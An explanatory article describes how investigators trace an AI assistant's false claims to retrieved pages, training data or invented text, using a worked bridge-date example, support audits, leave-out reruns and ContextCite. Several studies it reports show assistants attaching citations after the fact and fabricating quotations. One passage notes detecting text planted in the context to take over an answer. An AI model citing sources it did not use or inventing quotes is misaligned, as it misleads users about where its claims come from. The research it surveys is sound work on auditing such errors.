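# Tracing an AI Assistant's False Claim to Retrieval, Training Data or Unsupported Generation

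## The possible origins of a false claim

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language by running a large language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. When an assistant states something false, the claim can come from a document that its search step found or from text on which the developer trained the model. The model can also invent a plausible claim that nothing supports. The origin determines how the error can be fixed. A site owner can correct a bad web page in minutes. A falsehood learned in training may persist until the developer retrains the model, and an invented claim has no source to correct.

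### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they adjust the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that it gets better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, puts the size of this text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include web crawls, licensed and private datasets, printed works, some users' conversations and synthetic text written by other models. Synthetic text complicates tracing because a false sentence in the training data may have begun as another model's mistake.

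The developer then adjusts the weights further, in *post-training*, so that the network behaves as an assistant. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a later model, describes the same order of work. In it, Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which is roughly when the training text stops. A finished model's *parametric memory* is what it can state from its weights alone, and the weights contain no list of which page each fact came from.

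Many assistants can also search. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the technique of feeding search results to a model. The search query is often not what the user typed. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, the assistant typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. A ranking step then determines which passages the model will read. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens and retrieved the best 30 for each question with BM25, a formula that scores shared words. They then reordered those chunks with a neural ranker and gave the top five to the model.

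A page or file that reaches the model this way is a *retrieved document*. It becomes part of the *context*, which is everything the model reads when answering: instructions, conversation, stored notes about the user and retrieved documents. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for businesses that build on Claude, describes a basic search that loads every result into the context and newer versions in which the model writes code to filter the results before they enter the context. With the newer versions, a page can therefore appear among the search results even though the model never read the paragraph that contains the error.

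From the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A false date might not recur in a hundred more attempts, or it might recur in ninety-nine of them. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this process as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), the probability of the output y given the user's input x, the external context E, the model M, its training data T and the weights θ that training produced. A falsehood can enter through x, E or T, or arise when none of them contains it.

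### Three origins and some others

Take an invented example. A user asks an assistant when a certain bridge opened. The assistant answers 1931, and the correct year is 1934.

Suppose the search step returned a tourism page that wrongly says the bridge opened in 1931, and the assistant repeated the date accurately. Wallat and colleagues point out that a wrong answer like this can carry a correct citation, because the cited page does contain the claim. Now suppose the page correctly says that work on the bridge began in 1931 and that it opened in 1934, but the assistant misreads it and gives 1931 as the opening year. The two answers and their citations look identical, so a reader has to open the page to tell the errors apart.

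A model can also contradict a page that is clear. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) examined such errors in a small Llama 2 model, using only cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. It linked the errors to the network drawing more on knowledge stored in its weights (parametric memory) than on the retrieved text. In the bridge case, the context would include a page giving 1934, but the model would take 1931 from its weights.

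If the claim came from training data, the retrieved pages need not mention 1931. The trillions of training tokens might include, for example, a 1930 newspaper article announcing an opening planned for the following year, and several history sites that copied it. In a *closed-book rerun*, an investigator asks the same question again with retrieval switched off, and the model would probably still answer 1931. If the model reproduces the article's sentence word for word or nearly so, that sentence is *memorised text*, and an investigator with access to the training data can find it by searching for the words. The source is harder to find if the model restates the date in different words.

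In *unsupported generation*, neither the context nor any training text gives 1931 for this bridge. The training data included many bridges from the period, so 1931 is a plausible year, and the model happens to pick it at random. If asked again, the assistant might answer 1929 or 1933. Varied answers suggest that none of them has a source, but a model can also give the same invented date every time.

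Parts of the context other than retrieved documents can also introduce a falsehood. One is the *system instructions*, or system prompt, which is text that an assistant's operator places before the conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. In the bridge example, the false claim could arise because the city's tourist office runs the assistant and has pasted a fact sheet with the wrong year into the instructions.

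The user may supply the error. Someone who requests a paragraph on the bridge's grand opening in 1931 has already put the date into the context. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They tested models from 2025, including ones that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models left 26–42% of false presuppositions unchallenged on average, and 37–70% at the strongest level. Another language model judged the responses, though its labels closely matched those of human annotators in a check of about 400 responses.

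A false claim can also come, less visibly, from stored notes about the user. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a *personalisation-induced hallucination* (a hallucination is a fluent falsehood) as a case where the model's most probable answer to a question is correct without the user's history and wrong with it. If the user once mentioned a grandfather who crossed the bridge in 1931, a note of that conversation might bias the answer towards that date. The note might also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what the model searches for. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use stored memories when it rewrites a question as a search query, and a query that contains "1931" is more likely to find pages that contain it.

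### Support and causal origin

"Where did the claim come from?" can mean two things. A document *supports* a claim if it states or implies the claim, whether or not the model used that document. A document is a *causal origin* of a claim if the model would have been less likely to make the claim without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction, calling the first kind of attribution corroborative and the second contributive, but it limits the second to training data. As the paper notes, a sentence has the same supporting sources whichever model wrote it, but its causal origins depend on the model and, if retrieval was involved, on the particular run.

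A page can support a claim without having caused it, and the reverse is also possible. If the model would have answered 1931 from parametric memory anyway, a tourism page that gives 1931 supports the claim but did not cause it. If the model took 1931 from a page's sentence about the start of construction, that page caused the claim but does not support it, because the sentence dates a different event.

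The test for a causal origin is a difference between two probabilities:

P(claim with the document) − P(claim without the document)

An investigator can't get either number from a single answer, so they estimate both by running the question many times. Suppose the assistant gives 1931 in 82 of 100 runs with the tourism page in the context and in 6 of 100 runs without it. The difference of 0.76 is large, so the page is a causal origin. If the assistant had instead given 1931 in 80 of the 100 runs without the page, the difference would be 0.02, which random sampling could easily produce. The page would then have added little or nothing, at least while the model's other sources were enough to produce the date on their own.

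An *ablation* removes one part of the input to see whether the output changes. Doing the same with training data requires comparing two models, one trained with the document and one without it. Retraining a large model for every suspect document is impractical, so researchers instead compute an *influence score*, which estimates how much one training example changed the probability of the output.

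The investigator must also decide beforehand what counts as the same claim. Worledge and colleagues use the moon's diameter as an example. If removing a source changes the answer from "3,475 kilometers" to "3,475,000 meters", the content stays the same, but if the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content has changed. In the bridge example, a shift from "1931" to "the early 1930s" would also change the content, and the new answer would be true.

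A citation often establishes at most that a document supports a claim, even though it looks like a statement of where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They suspected that models often answer from parametric memory and then attach whichever document seems to match, which they called *post-rationalisation*. To test this, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built for RAG, appended them to other documents, and asked the questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had marked as relevant but had not cited.

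Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also subtracted the rate at which the model cited a passage without the planted words from the rate with them. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers copied four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the episode. Planting words in retrieved but uncited passages raised the citation rate by 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percentage points on three sets of questions about Wikipedia material, and by 2.9 points on a set drawn from the wider web.

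Without the subtraction, some of their results would have looked far worse. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, but the rate before planting was 100%.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. Neither directly shows that the original citations pointed to documents the model had not used, because planting the words made the doctored passage resemble the claim. The percentages measure how easily a model can be made to cite a document that was not the source of its claim, and they are a poor estimate of how many everyday citations are unfaithful.

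### Who can see what

The methods open to an investigator depend on where the investigator stands.

| Position | Has access to | Methods within reach |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, its citations, the cited pages as they now stand | Checking the claim against cited pages; asking again in other words or with stored notes off |
| Deployer | Also the system instructions and logs of conversations and searches | Removing documents and rerunning; closed-book reruns; some tests for memorised text |
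| Developer | Also the weights, the model's internal activity and the training data | Reading internal activity; searching the training data; influence scores |

A user can open the cited pages, but a list of sources may include pages the answer is not based on. OpenAI's help page describes a panel that shows cited sources together with "other relevant links". The style of an answer does not help much either. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) collected 3,019 high-confidence short answers from the model that Apple ships on its devices, 2,161 of them wrong. They trained a classifier to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The study tested one small model, and the style of larger assistants' answers may be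 more revealing. But if users cannot tell from the wording that an answer is false, they are unlikely to be able to tell where the false claim came from that way.

A *deployer* is a business that builds a product on a model, often somebody else's. A deployer that runs its own search system can store every passage exactly as the model read it, then remove one and rerun the question. A hosted search tool gives the deployer less information. Anthropic's tool returns the query, each page's address, title and date of last update, up to 150 characters of text per citation, and the page content in encrypted form. To find out what the tourism page contained, the deployer has to fetch it again, and the tourist office may have corrected the date by then. The deployer can also block a domain and ask again, but this is a crude ablation because it can remove much more than one page, and other results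 may take their place.

Deployers can normally see system instructions, but users cannot. Grok became an exception after its May 2025 incident. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

The developer can use every method. Outsiders can also read the model's internal activity if the developer has released the weights, but developers usually keep training data private. Anthropic's training data summary for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but otherwise lists only broad kinds of site, which is much too general to establish whether the model trained on a given article about a bridge. The release described in *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, includes the data mixes used to train the base model and a pool of 9 trillion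 tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining. For closed models, outsiders rely on *membership inference*, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data.

A developer can also embed detectable markers in training documents before any false claim appears. Pang and colleagues note that markers give explicit attribution but require the developer to change how it prepares data or trains the model. Tracing that starts only after the false claim appears yields a ranking of candidates or a probability.

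## Checking the claim against the retrieved documents

The most direct way to trace a false claim is to read the documents the assistant retrieved. In a *support audit*, an investigator compares each claim in an answer with those documents, or at least with the cited pages, and decides whether any of them supports it.

### Auditing the bridge answer

Suppose the assistant's full answer was "It opened in 1931, replaced a ferry and was the longest bridge in the county." One page may support the claim about the ferry while no page supports the date. The investigator therefore splits the sentence into *atomic claims*, which state one fact each, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, such as "The bridge opened in 1931". This rewriting matters because a citation may follow a single word. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the model attached a citation to the word "tallest", which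 an investigator would have to expand into "The emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world" before checking it.

In large audits, a language model splits the text into claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used one in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* to split the summaries that Google displays above its search results. Two annotators checked 1,379 claims that the model extracted from 100 summaries. Only 24 of these were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about 17% of those in the summaries. The audit would miss any falsehood among them. An investigator tracing one known falsehood can avoid this problem by writing out the claim by hand.

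The investigator then pairs the claim with passages, first from the page cited directly after it, next from the answer's other citations, and finally from pages that the search returned but the assistant did not cite.

For each pair, the question is one of *entailment*: a passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *Natural language inference* models are networks that estimate the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, combine two of these probabilities into a score:

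P(passage entails claim) − P(passage contradicts claim)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an irrelevant passage scores near 0. Xu and colleagues instead had Grok 4.1 Fast, a general-purpose language model, choose among five labels. The table applies their labels to the claim that the bridge opened in 1931; it actually opened in 1934.

| Label | What the retrieved pages contain | Result of the audit |
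|---|---|---|
| Clear | A tourism page gives 1931 as the opening year | Source was wrong |
| Vague | A page dates the opening to the early 1930s | Decade supported; exact year not in any source |
| Ambiguous | One page gives 1931 and another gives 1934 | One source was wrong |
| Incorrect | A page dates the start of work to 1931 and the opening to 1934 | Source was misread |
| Omitted | The pages describe the bridge but give no opening year | Not in any source |

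One of Google's summaries said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but its references described a fly-by, so the claim was labelled "incorrect". Another named a Coachella festival ticket seller that none of its references mentioned, so that claim was labelled "omitted".

Entailment doesn't show whether a claim is true, so the investigator can conclude that a source was wrong only after checking the opening year against an independent record, such as the city's archive. In the right-hand column, "Source was misread" covers any contradiction between page and answer. If the page gives 1931 as the year work began, the model probably mistook it for the opening year. If the page contains only 1934, the model probably took 1931 from parametric memory or made it up. A claim marked "Not in any source" could also have come from parametric memory or been made up, or it could have come from the system instructions,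 stored notes or the user's own words. The investigator can audit those last three in the same way as a web page.

Automatic judges do this work fairly well. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 verdicts for each of five labels and had two people judge the same claims again. The people agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts, and the accuracy was 95.6% after adjusting for how common each label is. Both wrong verdicts were too generous. One was among the 20 "clear" verdicts. If 5% of all 82,933 "clear" verdicts were too generous, about 4,100 claims would deserve a weaker label, though a sample of 20 is too small to estimate that rate precisely. For a single incident, a person should read the passage rather than rely on an automatic judge.

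### Splitting the question into facets

A wrong answer to a compound question may come from one bad step. If a user asks how long the bridge took to build, the assistant needs both the year work began and the year the bridge opened, but the retrieved pages may contain only one of them. Elchafei and colleagues therefore split the question into minimal sub-questions, which they call *facets*. For each facet, they retrieve the five most similar passages, each about 300 tokens long, and record how relevant each passage is to the facet and how well it supports the model's answer.

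The model answers each facet three times. Once, it must use only the passages and may reply that they contain no answer. Another time, it may combine the passages with its own knowledge. The last time, it answers without the passages. The pattern of successes and failures determines which of five categories the facet falls into.

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are all small and now several generations old. They used 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 1,500 medical questions. The HotpotQA questions broke down into 24,039 facets and the medical questions into 11,007.

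| Category | Pattern | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | Passages on the right topic contradict the answer or fail to support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | The model fails with passages alone but succeeds once it can use its own knowledge | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The model fails without passages but succeeds with them | 38.1% | 37.6% |
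| Robust | The model succeeds in all three modes | 19.0% | 13.6% |

The models differed a great deal. On the medical questions, the share of overridden facets was 12.5% for Gemini and 38.2% for Llama.

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore good evidence far more often than the search fails to find it. Their worked example casts doubt on this. The question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The model gave no answer when restricted to the retrieved passages, but correctly named Billy Vessels from its own knowledge. The passages were highly relevant to the facet about who had played in the game, with similarity up to 0.82, but their support score for the answer was 0.00. The researchers categorized the facet as "overridden" even though the model had no evidence to override.

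That category also includes only cases where the model succeeds once it can use its own knowledge, so it should consist largely of correct answers. The 28.4% and 42.3% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often a model states something false because it ignored a page.

Comparing the three modes is still useful for tracing a false claim. Another question asked for the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. GPT-4o mini gave the correct answer, "Serb", without passages, but answered "Bosnian" when it had passages and could also use its own knowledge. This suggests that something in the passages caused the error, although a single run of each mode cannot rule out chance.

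### Citations that point to the wrong page

Outside the laboratory, an investigator often has only the citations as evidence. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured how often a cited document fails to support the sentence that cites it. They gave two small Llama models up to 15 documents per topic and had them write long reports with one citation per sentence. A much larger Llama model then judged each citation. The 3-billion-parameter model got 93 of 301 citations wrong (31%), and the 8-billion-parameter model got 107 of 572 wrong (19%).

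Two people checked 100 of these judgements. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge averaged 0.68 with the human labels, and the two people scored 0.71 with each other. The judge therefore agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but they disagreed fairly often about whether a document supports a sentence.

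A bad citation does not mean that the claim is false. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a medicine for which one document gives a dose of 100 mg and another gives 10 mg. The model correctly writes 100 mg but cites the document with 10 mg. An investigator who opened only that document would conclude that the model had misread it, when the model had only cited the wrong document. The researchers mainly aimed to detect bad citations from the model's internal activity, and they did not count how many of the 200 they found were of this kind.

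Support on an uncited page is common in ordinary use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people, together with the search results behind the answers. The researchers also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts on models from the same four companies. Across both settings, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. For 14–53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the only support was on a page the assistant retrieved but never cited. Upwards of 15–20% had no support on any retrieved page.

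These proportions make sense because assistants cite few of the pages they retrieve. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 43 addresses per prompt, and its answers cited about 13% of them. Grok's answers cited under 2% of the addresses its searches returned. An audit of Grok that checked only the cited pages would therefore put many claims in the "not in any source" group even though the model had retrieved a source for them.

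The automatic judges agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, which is good. But in the worst case, if the judges had overlooked support for the claim in every disagreement, those errors would make up more than a third of the claims that seemed to have no source. The researchers also judged the scraped versions of pages, some of which may have changed since the assistant read them. They rated claims for factuality on a scale up to 5, and ChatGPT's averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when nothing did. A missing source is a warning sign, though many claims without one are true.

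Some answers have no citation to check. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put 651 queries to three services between June and September 2026 and found that 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 95.8% of Perplexity's cited no page. Perplexity is known for its long lists of links, so its figure is odd and may reflect how the researchers accessed the service.

### Large audits of deployed assistants

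The largest audit by human experts is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had a significant problem with sourcing and 20% had one with accuracy.

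Besides unsupported claims, "sourcing" problems here include answers with no sources and answers that describe their sources in ways nobody could verify. Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate would have been about 18%. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, a request ordinary users rarely make. Assistants were also improving at the time. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

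The individual cases are more useful for tracing than the totals. ChatGPT misread a source when it credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with a remark by the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The article it cited named her correctly. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the evaluators could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Perplexity also took a claim about the social shame of owning a Tesla from a satirical column and presented it as fact. A support audit would pass that answer, because the column does contain the claim.

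Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Quotations are the easiest claims to check, because a reader only has to look for the exact words in the source.

Newer audits focus on Google's AI Overviews and rely on automatic judges. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews, from which they extracted 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7% of all claims, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not address 7.0%. The researchers compare this with an earlier evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50–90% of statements lacked full support.

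The 7.0% figure probably overestimates the share of claims with no source. The researchers could not reliably read social media and video sites, so they left those pages out. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for almost 13% of all citations in the overviews, and some of the missing support may be on those sites. The sample is also unusual, since half of the searches were about sport and all came from one location in the United States.

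A second audit of the same product seems much less favourable. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. The overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

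Much of the gap between 11% and 56% comes from what was counted. Xu and colleagues counted single claims, and their overviews contained about 13 each. If every claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an overview would have a 1 − 0.89¹³, or about 78%, chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would lower that figure, so the two audits need not conflict. Their methods also differed, since Oumi extracted the exact text fragment that an overview claimed to use, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of each page. Oumi used its own commercial model to judge support and corrected its estimates using a hand-checked accuracy rate for its judges.

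Oumi's results also show that answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often. A model that has learned more in training can give more correct answers that do not appear in the pages it cites. This makes tracing harder, because when such a model makes a mistake, its citations are less likely to lead to the origin.

### Correct citations attached after the answer

Suppose the assistant cites the tourism page for its claim about the bridge, and the page does give 1931. The page supports the claim, but the claim may not have come from it. The assistant may have generated the year first and then found a citation to match, which is called post-rationalisation.

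How well a citation shows where a claim came from depends on how the system adds it. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for pages to match it, so their citations cannot show the claim's source. Others retrieve documents before writing but add citations through a separate search afterwards, and those citations cannot show the source either. If the model writes the citations along with the answer, they may reflect the documents it used, but this is not guaranteed. An investigator should ask the deployer how the product adds citations before giving them any weight.

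Wallat and colleagues chose Command R+ for their planting experiment because it writes its citations directly, which made them more likely to be faithful. Besides the doctored documents already described, they planted phrases in documents that the model had cited for a different statement, and the model cited 55% of those documents.

The experiment tested whether adding an irrelevant document changes a citation, which should not happen if the citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues propose a further condition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer by another route. In the bridge case, a deployer could change the date in the stored copy of the tourism page to 1928 and repeat the question several times. If the assistant switches to 1928, it is taking the date from the page. If it keeps answering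 1931, it has another source for the date, and correcting the tourist office's website might not fix the error.

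## Removing documents and rerunning the question

A deployer that has kept the right records can remove a page and rerun the question many times to test whether the page caused a false claim. The test requires a close copy of the original conditions, but not the model's weights or training data.

### What a replay needs

To replay an answer, the deployer must have saved:

- the exact version of the model, since one product name can cover many versions over time
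- the full prompt, including the system instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user
- the retrieved text as the model read it, in the same order
- the sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one

Live web search makes the retrieved text hard to preserve. If the deployer asks again with search on, the assistant may write different queries and the search engine may rank the pages differently, so the rerun may test a different context. The deployer can avoid this by pasting the saved passages into the prompt, unless a hosted search tool returned them encrypted.

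A provider can cause a similar problem by changing the model behind a product name, or the instructions and filters around it, without announcing the change. The provider may also have retired the old version by the time somebody reports the error.

The deployer should therefore start by replaying the unmodified prompt, say, 100 times. If the assistant answers 1931 in 80 of those runs, the error is common enough to experiment on. If it never answers 1931, the true rate is probably below 3%. Either the user saw a rare answer or something has changed since, and removing pages won't show what caused the error.

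If the answer changes in a single rerun after a page is removed, that is weak evidence that the page mattered, because a model's answer can change even when its input stays the same. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of a set of control questions when given identical inputs.

### Closed-book reruns

The easiest ablation is a closed-book rerun, which asks the same question without the retrieved documents. If the assistant still answers 1931 about as often as before, it can make the error without them. If the answer changes, something in the retrieved text probably contributed. The system instructions and stored notes remain in the context, so the deployer has to remove those separately.

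If the model still answers 1931 after the documents are removed, it could be recalling the date from training or guessing consistently. In the original run, it may have copied the date from a page even though it could have produced the date without one.

The rerun also shows whether the model learned anything about the subject in training, which matters for later tests. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models for this by asking for facts such as capitals and book authors with no misleading text in the prompt. In the Pythia family, the share of correct answers rose from 13% for the smallest model to 53% for the largest. The smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models named none of the book authors. When the researchers then put a false author in the prompt, these models almost never gave the true one. Because they hadn't learned the true authors,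 this result doesn't show that they favor the context over memory.

### Leaving out one document

Removing one document at a time can help trace the false claim to a particular page. Suppose the search returned pages A, B and C, and the deployer estimates how likely the assistant is to answer "1931" when different sets of these pages are in the context.

| Pages in the context | P("1931") | Drop |
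|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 | |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| C only | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Removing page A or page B alone barely changes the probability of the wrong year, but removing both lowers it by 0.70. A deployer who tested only single removals would wrongly rule out both pages. Both pages probably give the wrong year, so the model can take it from either one when the other is missing. The two single drops add up to only 0.07, and the other 0.63 appears only when both pages are gone. The remaining 0.10 could come from page C, the rest of the context, parametric memory or a guess.

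The small drops are also hard to measure. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 is about 0.06, which is larger than the difference itself. The deployer would need roughly 560 runs in each condition for a drop of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. A drop of 0.70 would be fairly clear after ten runs in each.

This kind of redundancy is common because a search returns pages on the same subject. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which three AI agents all give the same perfect answer. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so removing one at a time gives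 none of them credit.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in long documents such as financial reports, where the text often restates a figure from a chart. They gave four models six pages per question and masked the passage the benchmark listed as the answer's source. When another passage repeated the fact, 76–94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. When the researchers masked every copy they had found, only 20–53% stayed correct. Overall, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the first mask but not the second. For those answers, someone who masked only one passage would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the fact.

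The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose facts that had copies. They studied correct answers, but the same should hold for a falsehood that several websites have copied.

The remedy is to group the pages that make the same claim and remove them together. In the bridge case, the deployer would search all the retrieved text for "1931", read each match, and remove every page that gives it as the opening year. Reading the matches is important because a figure such as 41% can appear in a report many times with unrelated meanings. When Yuan and colleagues accepted every passage that contained the key words or numbers, they found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the pages they selected had one.

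As a control, a deployer should also remove irrelevant text of the same length. In the same experiments, masking random lines changed 3.7–10.1% of correct answers. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two passages state the same fact, masking one or both cannot reveal which one the model read, even when the group removal is well controlled.

### Leaving out random subsets

Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test a random sample of subsets and use the results to estimate how much each part of the context mattered. The procedure has five steps:

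1. Split the context into *d* sources. The researchers mainly used sentences, but paragraphs or whole documents also work.
2. Draw a random subset, keeping each source with probability 1/2. Record it as a list *v*, with 1 for each source kept and 0 for each source removed.
3. Give the model the reduced context and the question, and compute the probability *p(v)* of the original answer. The model does not write a new answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.
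4. Convert the probability to a *logit*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which makes it easier to fit with a straight line.
5. Repeat this for at least 32 subsets, then fit the equation below with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many of the weights to zero.

logit *p(v)* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₐ*v*ₐ, where the last term belongs to source *d*

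Each weight *w* is the score of one source. A high score means the original answer was much more probable with that source in the context. To trace one claim instead of the whole answer, the investigator computes the probability of only the words that state the claim, holding the earlier part of the answer fixed.

In one of the researchers' examples, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while ordinary regression would need at least 98. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, explains that LASSO can work with fewer subsets because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage.

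Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time and scoring sentences by the model's attention.

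The ContextCite paper also tested whether its method could find text that somebody had inserted into the context to take over the answer. Its summary reports that the method ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time. The detailed results are more mixed, with 98.8% for one type of attack on Llama-3-8B but 90% and 85% for two types on Phi-3-mini. Both Phi-3-mini figures come from sets of only about 20 cases.

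The runs take about 32 times as much compute as producing the original answer. The investigator can do them in parallel and reuse the results to trace every claim in the same answer.

Random subsets work better than single removals in the bridge example because a quarter of them lack both page A and page B. Suppose page C has no effect. If the fit covers all four combinations of A and B equally, and the small LASSO penalty is ignored, A gets a weight of 1.88 and B gets 1.71. Removing A alone lowers the logit by only 0.29, and removing B alone lowers it by only 0.12. If one page had caused the whole fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.10, its weight would have been 3.58, so the fit divides the effect almost evenly between A and B.

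Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of split when they ran ContextCite on their documents. A passage with copies scored about a third as much as a passage without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as one passage without copies. An investigator who looked only at the top few scores could easily miss the copies.

More copies make the problem worse. If five pages give the wrong year, on average only one random subset in 32 omits all five. With 32 subsets, there is a 36% chance that every one contains the falsehood, and the fit would then have little information about the pages' effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets and checking whether the fitted equation predicts their results.

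The method can also miss a source when one claim follows from another. If the assistant writes that the bridge opened in 1931 and is 95 years old, the age follows from the date already in the answer, so removing the tourism page may barely affect the probability of "95", even though the date came from that page. Removing single sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a page describes two bridges, deleting the sentence that names the second could make "It opened in 1931" refer to the first.

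ContextCite needs the model's probability for a given answer. Without it, the deployer has to generate new answers for every subset of documents and compare them. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports that this makes the scores unstable when a language model judges whole answers, because the judge can give different marks to answers that mean nearly the same thing. Counting how often one narrow claim, such as "1931", appears in the answers should avoid most of this problem.

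### Screening a long answer

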